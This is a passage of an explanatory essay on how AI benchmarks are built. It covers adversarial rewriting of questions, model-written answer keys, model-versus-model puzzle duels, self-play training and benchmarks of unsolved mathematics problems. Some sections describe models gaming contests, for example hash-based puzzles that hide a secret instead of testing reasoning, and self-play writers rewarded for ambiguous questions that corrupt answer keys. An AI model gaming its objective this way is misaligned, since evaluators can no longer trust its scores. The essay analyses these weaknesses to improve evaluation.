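The writer first lists realistic ways to complicate the material. In a company report, it might add a table row that resembles the one the solver needs, or move a figure into a footnote. In each of four search rounds, the writer then makes 11 variants of the lowest-scoring version so far, and the solver answers each acceptable variant ten times. The program keeps up to five versions with the lowest scores. In one case, the writer added only ceremonial clauses and addresses to a non-disclosure agreement, and the largest solver's score fell from ten out of ten to three.

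Removing a necessary fact would also lower the score, so the program has to tell hard variants from broken ones. It first has a model list the facts on which the original answer depends and exactly what the question asks for. Three more model calls check whether the variant preserves all of these, and at least two must agree that it does. Another three calls judge whether the text looks like a real document of its kind, and ordinary code confirms that the format is intact. The program also rejects any variant that the solver gets wrong all ten times. This catches some broken variants but also discards the hardest valid ones. A solver choosing among three labels can also guess the recorded answer by luck, which would let a broken variant through.

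Average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on FinQA, 36 on PubMedQA and 16 on ContractNLI. When the same writer rewrote each question once, without seeing any solver's results on it, accuracy hardly changed and rose slightly on PubMedQA. So the search finds material on which these solvers fail more often. The middle-sized solver's accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 77.7% to 33.5%, about what random guessing among three answers would give. Either the abstracts became much harder to interpret, or some edits changed which answer they support.

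Kumaran and colleagues tried to settle this by showing people 40 edited questions, half of which had passed the correctness check. The participants accepted 39, including 19 of the 20 that had failed, so either the check was too strict or the participants missed the faults. In a second study, the researchers wrote and labelled their own sound and broken edits for FinQA and ran the check on them. Its results matched their labels on 18 of 21. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small and does not include PubMedQA, where accuracy fell most.

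A long search is also more likely than a single rewrite to get a broken question past the check. If ten of a question's 44 variants are broken and the check wrongly accepts one broken variant in twenty, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. The search is then likely to choose it, because solvers do so badly on it. Luck can also make a variant look harder than it is. If a solver has a 70% chance of answering each of the 44 variants correctly and tries each one ten times, its lowest score will typically be four out of ten. If the same ten responses are used both to select a variant and to report its score, part of the measured fall is due to chance. A builder can avoid this by collecting new responses to the chosen variants, just as AutoBencher's program writes a larger test on the topic it selects.

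### Whether the questions are new

AutoBencher's measure of novelty shows whether a test ranks models differently from existing tests, not whether the models have seen its questions before. Many of its facts come from Wikipedia, which developers routinely use for training. The MATH² builders had more trouble with originality. When they gave a model only a list of skills, most of its questions were faulty, tedious or too close to existing ones. They credit much of the later improvement to pairing skills at random. Their reviewers had never seen a question like the one about k³ − k.

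*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, June 2026) suggests that models can't yet judge originality reliably, which matters because people can't read thousands of drafts. The researchers reconstructed the research questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. They then gave models the earlier work each paper built on and had them propose five questions of their own. For a sample of 50 papers, two experts and two models judged whether the paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious.

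| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Both experts favoured the published questions, while both models favoured GPT-5.5's, though the experts agreed with each other only 60% of the time and may have recognised some questions from well-cited papers. The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. The models came closer to this view when given a more specific instruction. Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini to rate, from 0 to 3, how closely each question was tied to a single source, and it gave GPT-5.5's questions 1.35 and the published ones 0.47. Automatic measures of text similarity disagreed with the experts, placing the published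 questions closer to the background papers.

A question can also be new but not worth asking. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, November 2025) compared how 12 models and 63 people with some university mathematics rated competition problems for interest and difficulty. The average interest ratings of people and models agreed fairly well, with squared correlations from about 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two halves of the human group. These figures are rough because there were only 18 problems.

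However, the models seemed to rate interest differently than people do. For the reasoning models, the squared correlation between a model's ratings of interest and difficulty was about 0.9 or higher, compared with an average of 0.47 for people. A builder who asks such a model for interesting problems may therefore get mostly problems it rates as difficult. Mishra and colleagues also had models write problems, and concluded that people find them engaging once someone has removed the invalid ones.

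### When the writer supplies the key

Suppose a model writes 100 questions and its own answers become the key, but only 80 of them are right. A solver that answers all 100 correctly scores 80, because the key is wrong on the other 20, while a copy of the writer that repeats the same mistakes scores 100. Such a test can be useful for solvers weaker than the writer, but it can't show that a solver is stronger than the writer. Having the writer solve each question several times removes occasional mistakes but leaves the ones it makes consistently.

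Giving the writer extra information is an easy way to loosen this limit. ChatGPT answered more than 97% of the questions in an earlier collection that a model had written from memory, but only around 60% of those from AutoBencher, which gives the writer such information. Some of that gap arises because AutoBencher also searches for topics on which models do poorly. The writer loses its advantage if the solver can look up the same articles or run the same code, as many current systems can. CHASE instead loosens the limit by having models check each small addition to a question.

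For some safety tests, the correct answer is known in advance, because the right response to a harmful request is to decline. The question writer therefore doesn't need information on how to carry out the request. Human checkers judged 98.4% of AutoBencher's requests harmful. The requests drew harmful responses 38% of the time on average, compared with 28% for HarmBench, a human-written set. Such requests help test whether a model refuses, but not how well it reasons.

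HARDEN gets its answer keys from people, so the model that writes its questions never has to solve them either. Solvers' scores fell by an average of 23 points, which shows how much difficulty the edits can add if the edited questions are sound. But the writer was a stronger model than the solvers, and the solvers ran with their reasoning mode off, so the result may not hold for a solver stronger than the writer.

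The best evidence that a model can help write questions beyond its own ability comes from MATH². GPT-4 Turbo drafted 116 of the 210 questions and scored 49.5% on the finished set. Even o1-preview, which scored higher than any of the models that wrote the questions, missed 24%. The answer keys depended on reviewers, who changed nearly half of the solutions. They could spot mistakes and correct them because the questions used school mathematics.

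## Having models set questions for one another

When a single model writes both a test and its answer key, the model's mistakes limit what the test can measure. Several models can partly avoid this limit by writing questions for one another. Each model competes to write questions the others can't answer, so the test should get harder whenever a stronger model joins.

Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy competed in much the same way. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 1535 duel between Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia. Each man set the other thirty problems, and whoever solved more in fifty days would win. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. Tartaglia had worked out how to solve cubic equations when no general method was public, but spectators could check his answers without knowing how he found them. For example, anyone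 can confirm that x = 2 solves x³ + 6x = 20 by adding 8 and 12.

### Puzzles that a program can mark

Henniger and Poesia (2026) built a contest around this kind of check in *The Token Games*. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns true or false, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return true. One puzzle, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, requires positive whole numbers u and v such that u² − 61v² = 1, with v greater than 10¹⁷. The smallest solution has v = 226,153,980, so the solver needs a way to get larger solutions from it. Checking a proposed answer takes only a few multiplications.

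Each turn of a duel has two steps.

1. The writer submits a puzzle and its own solution, and a program runs the function on that solution. If the function does not return true, the opponent gets a point and the turn ends.
2. Otherwise the opponent sees the function, but not the writer's solution or notes, and looks for an input that works. If it fails, the writer gets a point. If it succeeds, neither model does.

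The models then swap roles. A duel has 14 turns, and both models can see the earlier puzzles and results. Gemini lost its turn at the first step with the puzzle above because it made a multiplication error while working out its own solution.

Henniger and Poesia ran the contest with 18 models. Each pair met six times, which made 918 duels and 12,852 puzzles and cost about $2,350. Opponents solved 56% of the puzzles, and another 28% failed because the writer's own solution was wrong. Writers won a point on the remaining 16%. GPT-5.4 was the best writer, winning 60.4% of its turns, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 won only 1.8%.

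The results feed into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If models A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, the chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

This is the Rasch formula on a different scale, with an opponent's rating in place of a question's difficulty. GPT-5.4 finished about 300 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.85 per duel if a draw counts as half a win. The three repetitions of the tournament gave nearly the same ranking, with rank correlations of about 0.95, so running it once, for a third of the money, would have been enough.

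The ratings also agree fairly well with tests written by people. The rank correlation is 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam, 0.77 with a subset of GPQA, 0.72 with SWE-Bench Pro (a test of software engineering), 0.77 with a test built on text adventure games and 0.84 with the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles. Each figure is based on only 13 to 17 models. After a correction for running many tests at once, five of the 15 correlations in Henniger and Poesia's table miss the usual 0.05 threshold, all of them for Humanity's Last Exam or SWE-Bench Pro, although they write that all 15 survive the correction.

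A model's rank depends mostly on how well it writes puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved 450 of the 455 valid puzzles it received, which leaves almost no room to measure better solving at the top of the table. Henniger and Poesia argue that duels cannot saturate, because a stronger model can always set harder puzzles. The contest therefore depends on at least one model being able to write puzzles that the strongest solvers fail.

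### How writers win and lose points

A model does best by setting puzzles just within its own ability, but many models set puzzles that were too hard for themselves or too easy for their opponents. Gemini 3 Flash failed its own puzzles about half the time. GPT-5.5 failed 10% of its own at its normal setting, and 66% when it reasoned only briefly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never failed its own puzzles, but its opponents solved more than 80% of them.

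Many of the failures were arithmetic errors. DeepSeek V3.2 asked for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117. Its own answer, 123,456, leaves a different remainder. Examples like this suggest that the models had to calculate without running code. Models also lost points for formatting. Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended solution to one puzzle but lost the turn because it put the answer between backticks.

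Writers did adjust a little during a duel. Opponents solved 84% of the valid puzzles on the first turn and 74% on the last. Over the same turns, the share of puzzles that failed on the writer's own solution rose from 23% to 28%.

Some puzzles tested memory. GPT-5.5 based one on the first block of the Bitcoin ledger, and the solution was one number out of about 4.3 billion. Claude Opus 4.7 solved it from memory. Henniger and Poesia conclude that puzzles based on memorised facts are usually a poor strategy, since an opponent may have memorised the same facts. This is reasonable when the models have trained on similar material, but a model could still win points with an obscure value that only it has memorised.

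One-way functions are a more serious problem. They are easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse them. The usual examples are hash functions, which scramble an input of any length into a string of fixed length. A writer that reasons no better than its opponent can choose a secret input, publish the scrambled result and ask for the input. The contest's instructions are to make puzzles as hard as possible, and they do not forbid this. About half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, and about half of GPT-5.5's involved cryptography. Three models, one of them also a contestant, attempted all the valid puzzles outside the duels. They solved 45% of the cryptographic puzzles and 36% of those that used a hash with a secret key, but 94% of those about the digits of a number.

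A model should be unable to solve its own puzzle without its notes if the puzzle is hard only because it hides a secret. To test this, Henniger and Poesia gave each model its own puzzles again in a new conversation. Their counts imply that GPT-5.4 solved 332 of the 431 puzzles that its opponents had failed to solve, and GPT-5.5 solved 254 of 273. Neither GPT-5.4 nor its opponents could solve the remaining 99 of its puzzles from the function alone. The check is imperfect, because a second copy of a model may think of the same secret numbers and phrases as the first.

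### Mathematics problems with a contestant as referee

Most mathematics problems do not come with a program that can check answers, so MathDuels needs a referee. Xu and colleagues entered 19 models, counting some twice because they ran at both high and low reasoning effort. Each model wrote 30 problems, five in each of six areas of mathematics. It wrote each problem in three stages: it wrote instructions for creating a hard problem in the given area, followed them to produce a problem and an answer, and then revised the problem to require deeper reasoning.

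Xu and colleagues tested what each stage contributes by having the four strongest writers produce problems using one, two or all three stages. Solvers made errors in 5.1% of 432 attempts when the writer produced the problem directly, 9.5% when it wrote instructions first and 25.0% when it also revised the problem. Letting solvers run code reduced the last figure only to 21.1%, so heavy calculation accounts for little of the difficulty. Revision can also introduce faults, so part of the increase in errors may come from faulty problems. Xu and colleagues don't report how many problems were faulty at each stage.

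Every model attempts all the problems except its own, on which it may have an advantage. In *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), a test of how well models understand indirect and playful Chinese online comments, most models scored higher on questions they had written themselves. The advantage does not seem to extend to other models from the same company. In the Token Games, solvers did no better on puzzles by a model from their own company.

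If all the solvers agree with the writer's answer, the problem stays in the set. If any of them disagrees, GPT-5.4 acts as verifier. It reads the problem, the writer's answer and the solvers' answers and reasoning, then decides whether the problem has a single well-defined answer and, if so, which answer is correct. It excluded 11 of the 570 problems.

The verifier can also correct a wrong answer key. Kimi K2.5 wrote a question asking how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This is the same as choosing hours on a clock face so that any two are at least three hours apart. There is 1 way to choose no hours, 12 ways to choose one, 42 to choose two, 40 to choose three and 3 to choose four, for a total of 98. Kimi's answer was 199. Sixteen models answered 98, which is now the key.

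A Rasch model then estimates each solver's ability and each problem's difficulty from the 10,062 attempts at valid problems. A model's writing rating is the average difficulty of its problems, and its final rating is the mean of its solving and writing ratings. A writer can earn credit for a problem it answered incorrectly, but that problem's difficulty counts for no more than the average difficulty of the problems the writer answered correctly.

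All the solvers correctly answered the same 39% of the valid problems, so those problems could not show which solvers were stronger. Harder problems did not always look harder. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem full of advanced terms, and 17 models solved it. Only 11 solved another of its problems, which asked for the number of ways to colour the corners of a regular 12-sided figure with three colours, under a few rules about how often each colour appears and which colours may be neighbours. The topology problem has a fairly standard solution once a solver recognises the method, while the colouring problem has few clues about how to organise the count.

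Xu and colleagues say that the test grows harder as stronger models join. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by the other 17. The paper gives the number of problems by the two newest models as 275, which can't be right for this run, since two models writing 30 each produce 60. It can't be the number of attempts by the three earlier solvers either, because 60 problems allow at most 180. The 27.6% figure matches both 16 out of 58, which would fit if the verifier had excluded two of the 60 problems, and 76 out of 275, which may come from another run. If the true count is 58, the figure represents only 16 problems, though a gap that wide would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

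Using GPT-5.4 as the verifier is a weakness, because it is also a contestant and has the highest solving rating. If it makes the same mistake in both roles, its wrong answer can become the answer key. Xu and colleagues repeated the verification of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two verifiers agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time, and on the correct answer 99.4% of the time. They chose different answers in two cases, and a manual check showed that each had been wrong once.

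Those percentages are less reassuring than they seem, because the two verifiers may have picked out largely different problems as faulty. GPT-5.4 excluded about 2% of the problems overall, or about eight out of 414, and the verifiers disagreed about roughly ten. Gemini is also a contestant, with the highest overall rating, so the comparison cannot show whether the two strongest contestants share mistakes that an outsider would catch.

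### Aiming a question between two solvers

In both contests a writer gains by making its questions as hard as it can. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs two solvers and asks the writer for a mathematics question that exactly one of them will answer correctly. The question is too easy if both succeed and too hard if both fail.

The writer first has four rounds in which to probe the solvers. In one session, it faced a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a Qwen model with 27 billion. Both could find the remainder when 2023²⁰²³ is divided by 100, the tenth term of a sequence, and the expected number of dice rolls before two sixes in a row. Only the larger model could count the strings of eight letters, each A, B or C, in which A never comes immediately before B. For its final question, the writer changed this to strings of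 six letters chosen from A, B, C and D. Any of the four letters can follow a shorter valid string, except that B can't follow A, so the number of valid strings S obeys

S(n) = 4S(n − 1) − S(n − 2).

Starting from S(0) = 1 and S(1) = 4, this gives S(6) = 2,911. The larger solver found this answer and the smaller one did not, so the writer succeeded.

Pratt and colleagues ran each writer ten times on each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 solvers. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 44.9% of its 1,900 sessions, Qwen3.5-27B in 37.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 37.2%, Qwen3.5-4B in 27.2% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 25.2%. The weaker writers failed mostly because their questions were too easy. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst when both solvers were strong, which is when evaluators most need new questions.

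Probing made a large difference. Gemini wrote 50 questions without seeing any solver's responses, and when Pratt and colleagues tried each question on all the pairs, the success rate was 16.3%. In most of the other cases, the question was too easy. Gemini's general knowledge of what makes a problem hard was therefore much less useful than a few observations of the solvers.

The writer's own answer does not affect the scoring. Another copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro answers the final question three times, and the session counts only if all three answers agree. A solver is correct if it gives the same answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also the best writer, and three of the solvers belong to the Gemini family. Pratt and colleagues tested for bias by marking every session again with Claude Opus 5. No writer's success rate changed by more than 0.6 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same. This is better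 evidence than the MathDuels comparison, because Claude Opus 5 had no other role in the contest.

### Does writing a question take more ability than answering it?

Pratt and colleagues claim that a model that succeeds in Ask-E, by consistently writing questions at a given frontier, must have ability beyond that frontier. If so, an evaluator could measure a very strong model using weaker ones, which would only have to answer the questions it writes.

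The two-sided target is the best argument for the claim. Asking something too easy takes no skill, and anyone can ask for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. It is harder to write a question that the stronger of two solvers can answer and the weaker can't, because the writer has to judge what a solution would require. The better writers adjusted their questions to the target solvers. A separate model failed Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions much more often when Gemini was aiming at a stronger pair of solvers than when it was aiming at a weaker pair.

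But a writer can also hit a two-sided target without being able to solve its own question. For example, it can build a question from a hidden solution by multiplying two primes and asking for the factors, and change the difficulty by changing the length of the primes. With 16 possible lengths, four probes are enough to find one at which one solver succeeds and the other fails, because each probe can halve the range, provided the solvers behave consistently. Ask-E's checking model must be able to factor the number, but the writer only has to multiply. Pratt and colleagues compared their writers with one that had no probing rounds, but not with a simple program of this kind, which would show how much of the score requires mathematical ability.

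Luck can also satisfy the target. If two solvers answer correctly with chances p and q, independently of each other, the chance that exactly one is right is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

When both solvers are guessing at a yes-or-no question, p and q are each one half, and so is the result. A writer that asked only such questions would succeed in 50% of sessions, more than Gemini's 44.9%. Pratt and colleagues point out that requiring three matching answers from the checking model excludes questions such as the outcome of a coin toss. This requirement would not exclude a yes-or-no question that the checking model can answer but both solvers can only guess at.

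There is little sign that Gemini's successes came from guessing. The weaker solver of the pair was the one that answered correctly in only 75 of Gemini's 853 successful sessions, or 8.8%. Luck alone would give less than 50%, because Pratt and colleagues define the weaker solver as the one with fewer correct answers in the same ten sessions. With five successes per pair, luck would give about 31%. The observed figure is well below that, and it falls to 3.1% for pairs in which one solver is much larger than the other.

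The contests also provide a test of the claim, because they rate each model as both a writer and a solver. In the Token Games, the rank correlation between the two abilities is 0.81. The published MathDuels ratings give a correlation of about 0.6, with some large exceptions.

| Model and reasoning effort | Solving rating (rank of 19) | Writing rating (rank of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 2268 (1) | 1473 (2) |
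| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2214 (2) | 1624 (1) |
| Grok 4.20, high | 1950 (7) | 1020 (19) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 1264 (19) | 1226 (8) |

In MathDuels, Grok 4.20 solves well but mostly writes textbook exercises. Gemini 3 Flash at low effort is the worst solver, yet its problems were harder on average than those of 11 other models. This is possible partly because other models can supply the correct answer. The Token Games requires the writer to have a working solution, which may be one reason writing and solving ability are more closely correlated there.

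Strong solvers tend to be strong writers, but writing a question at some level of difficulty doesn't prove that the writer could answer it. Ask-E's results cannot establish that stronger claim, because its best writer was more capable than the solvers it wrote for. A more direct test would have a weak writer set questions for two solvers that are both stronger than it, and measure how often its questions distinguish them.

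Weaker solvers are useful for measuring a stronger writer only up to a point. Once two writers can both produce questions that separate every available pair of solvers, their scores no longer show which writer is better. Pratt and colleagues plan to add stronger solvers as they appear, but the checking model must then be at least as capable as those solvers. An evaluator without a model close to the strongest system in ability could confirm little more than that the system writes good questions for weaker models.

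### Training on questions that models write

If writing questions draws on the skills needed to answer them, practice at writing questions should improve a model's answers. Pratt and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on Ask-E with 12 solvers no stronger than itself. The model got the full reward for a question that exactly one solver answered correctly, a small reward for one that was too easy and a small penalty for one that was too hard. It got no feedback on whether its own answers were right. Its success rate as a writer rose in all three training runs. The table shows its average accuracy as a solver before and after training.

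| Test | Problems | Before | After (mean of three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.9% | 44.9% |

Across all 550 problems, the gain is about 0.8 percentage points. One of the three runs showed almost no improvement on IMO-AnswerBench, by far the largest test. The results are consistent with some transfer from writing problems to solving them, but the gains are too small to support a much stronger claim.

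Other researchers use self-play, in which a model learns by answering questions that it or a copy of itself has written. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several such systems. R-Zero rewards its question writer when the solver is uncertain and penalises repetitive questions. Absolute Zero writes its tasks as programs and runs the code to check solutions. SPICE takes its questions and reference answers from documents.

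A system like R-Zero may produce worse answer keys as training continues. Pratt and colleagues explain that the system takes the solver's most common answer as correct. This works well when the solver is usually right, but the question writer is rewarded for finding questions that the solver answers inconsistently. If the solver gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, the wrong answer becomes the key, and the solver then trains on it. The writer is also rewarded for ambiguous questions with two reasonable answers, because the solver answers those inconsistently too.

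It is also hard to tell whether the questions are getting better. In most self-play the solver improves along with the writer, so a steady failure rate could mean that the questions are becoming harder or that more of them are broken. Ask-E keeps its solvers fixed, so success rates from different stages of training can be compared. Absolute Zero runs code to check answers, which protects the answer key from errors but restricts the questions to tasks a program can check. *Search Self-play* (2025) argues that earlier methods cannot go beyond what the model already knows. Its writer bases questions on retrieved documents, which the system then uses to verify the answers.

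## Using questions that nobody has answered yet

An evaluator can collect questions that people have tried and failed to answer, or ask about events that haven't happened yet, rather than invent hard ones. These questions have no answer key yet that could be leaked, memorised or wrong. Their difficulty also doesn't depend on a question writer's ability. A correct answer is worth having outside the test, because someone wanted it before the test existed.

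An evaluator who uses unsolved questions has no known answer to mark a response against, and often no assurance that an answer exists. Good unsolved questions are also scarce, so the tests tend to be small.

### Unanswered questions from the web

For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) downloaded about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites in Stack Exchange, a network where people post questions for other users to answer and vote on. The sites cover subjects from mathematics and physics to history and science fiction. They then filtered the questions in three stages.

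| Stage | Questions left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Download from 80 sites | about 3,000,000 | |
| Fixed rules | 33,916 | 1.1% |
| Language models | 7,685 | 22.7% |
| Human reviewers | 500 | 6.5% |

The rules required a question to be at least two years old and to have no answers, accepted or not. It also needed a minimum number of views (200 to 2,000, depending on the site) and net upvotes (5 to 75), and had to be in the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes. The age rule gives people time to find an answer, and the view and vote rules remove questions that attracted little interest.

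In the second stage, GPT-4o tried to answer each question. A reasoning model, o4-mini, then read the question and the attempt and judged five things, three times each:

- whether the question is clear and fully specified
- whether it is logically sound and solvable in principle
- whether its answer is objective and verifiable
- how likely GPT-4o's answer is to be correct
- how likely an expert is to be able to solve it

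A question passed if o4-mini answered yes to the first three every time, estimated GPT-4o's chance of being correct at 40% or less on average, and estimated an expert's at 70% or less.

The average estimate for GPT-4o's answers fell from 51.2% before this stage to 14.1% after it, and the estimate for experts fell from 77.8% to 32.2%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the questions became harder. But much of the fall was inevitable, because the filter removed every question with a high estimate and the averages come from the same estimates. Nobody had the right answers to check the estimates against. If o4-mini wrongly doubted a correct answer, an easy question would have counted as hard.

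Human reviewers then saw each remaining question with answers from three stronger models. They dropped duplicates, near-trivial questions and anything off topic. For many sites, though, they relied on the site's own moderation and took the top-ranked questions. Nie and colleagues also picked out 25 questions with especially many views and votes as a "diamond" set. In 2025, the best model's answers passed automatic screening on 15% of the 500 questions, but such screening can only rule out some wrong answers.

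### Open problems that a program can check

Mathematics has many unsolved problems for which a program can check a proposed solution. FrontierMath: Open Problems, the benchmark that Burnham's team was assembling, consists entirely of these. It began with 14 problems and grew to 50 in July 2026. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and a board of three mathematicians sorts them into four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even a problem in the lowest tier should be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams should have worked on it.

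Each problem has its own checking program, so the solver has to produce something concrete. In one problem, the solver must find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as the Mathieu group M23. The program can check a proposed polynomial quickly, but no known search method could find one. In other problems, mathematicians want a construction that works for every whole number. According to Epoch AI's account of the pilot version, *FrontierMath*, the solver then has to supply an algorithm, which the program tests on large numbers for which nobody has a construction. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

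Epoch AI runs each system four times on every problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run and access to Python, a command line and web search. It doesn't publish percentage scores. Once anyone solves a problem, later systems could look up the solution, so Epoch AI records who solved it and retires it.

The first AI solution settled a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 but failed to resolve, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Later cases show how hard it can be to assign credit. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) records that mathematicians found the M23 polynomial in August 2026 with help from AI, and that one of them thought the human and AI contributions were practically impossible to separate. Epoch AI listed that problem as solved by humans. A day later, it provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix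 of order 668 (a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places), although the announcement had named three people as well as Claude. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems in which AI was essential but did not work alone.

Epoch AI also removed five problems because of faults, according to the log. Two were not important enough, and AI systems have solved both. The checking programs for two others would have missed some correct solutions. The fifth requires a counterexample, and the smallest one may be too large to check.

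### Erdős problems and formal proofs

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not for an object that a program can test. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, covers some of these problems by requiring proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formally written proof.

The questions come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom catalogues them on a website, where 652 of 1,217 were still unsolved when the benchmark came out. He chose 68 conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting, and required that a solution to any of them merit a paper in a high-level journal (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Volunteers had already written 50 of the statements in Lean. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the translations.

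A system succeeds by proving either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair question. Each system gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

In the first, scored run, GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, at about $10,000 per success. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, raised GPT-6 Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the scored run, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

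One of the extra solutions answered a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, as do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had brought the largest number down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved in two of its four attempts that no such fraction exists. The cheaper of those two attempts cost $405, which was too much for either to count towards its score.

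Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came out together in October, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs.

### Problems solved but not yet published

Some hard questions have known answers that no solver could have seen. Mathematicians often prove a result months before they publish it, and the First Proof project uses these unpublished results as test questions. Each question therefore has a reference solution, and the people who found it can say how long it took.

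In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted a first batch of ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted (*First Proof*, 2026). Anyone could try the problems for about a week before the solutions appeared on 13 February. The organisers did not control how much help people gave the systems and did not grade the responses, so the batch has no official scores. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes "limited human supervision" of the company's own attempts. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts.

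*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules for the second batch. The organisers invited mathematicians to submit results that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They chose ten, balancing fields, regions and difficulty. Contributors could discuss their problem with an AI system only through a service that stored none of the conversation, and they agreed not to work for AI companies while the project ran.

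Contributors then used that service to test the candidate problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes. This removed two candidates. One followed immediately from a published result, and a model searching for the other found a paper that quickly gave the answer. None of the models solved any of the ten problems the organisers kept.

The organisers ran the final test themselves, on four systems built from publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists reviewed the proofs, and a proof passed if it needed at most minor corrections. Seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one system. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on four or five problems, depending on borderline cases. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six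 or seven. It also uses ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but can consult other models when it gets stuck.

The second batch also shows that unpublished problems can resemble published work. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands that he had already solved in print. He expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier solution to solve the variant fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years. Three systems solved the variant, all by adapting his published proof.

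Not every problem had a complete reference solution either. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov considered a weighted average of random 0s and 1s, each equal to 1 with probability p. They asked for which values of p the average is at least p with probability at least p. Their proof covers only values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that the bound may hold up to one third, but that proving it could be about as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

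A set of problems like this works properly only once, because the organisers publish the solutions afterwards. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports ten passes out of ten for the Ansatz system, counting a partial answer to the question about averages as a pass. Ansatz ran without web access, but the solutions had been public since June, so its result is hard to compare with the original scores. On 14 October, the organisers released results for a third batch, which tested five systems on new problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining these results with the second batch's, because the scoring rules also changed.

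### Letting events supply the answer

Questions about the future don't need an expert to supply the correct answers. A program can give a language model a recent news report and have it write a question, such as whether a central bank will lower its main interest rate before 1 March. The question must give a deadline, define what counts as a yes and name a source that will settle it. After the deadline, another model reads the source and records the outcome. A solver that answered before the outcome was known cannot have memorised it.

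These questions can still be faulty. If the bank has two main rates and lowers only one, both yes and no are defensible. The bank may already have announced its decision, or the outcome may be so close to certain that every solver gives the same forecast. The model that looks up the result can also misread it.

Even a few wrongly recorded outcomes can do a lot of damage, because good and mediocre forecasters score so similarly. Evaluators often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose certain events happen 70% of the time, and one solver always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 60%. If p is the share of outcomes recorded as yes, the first solver's average advantage is

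0.2p − 0.13.

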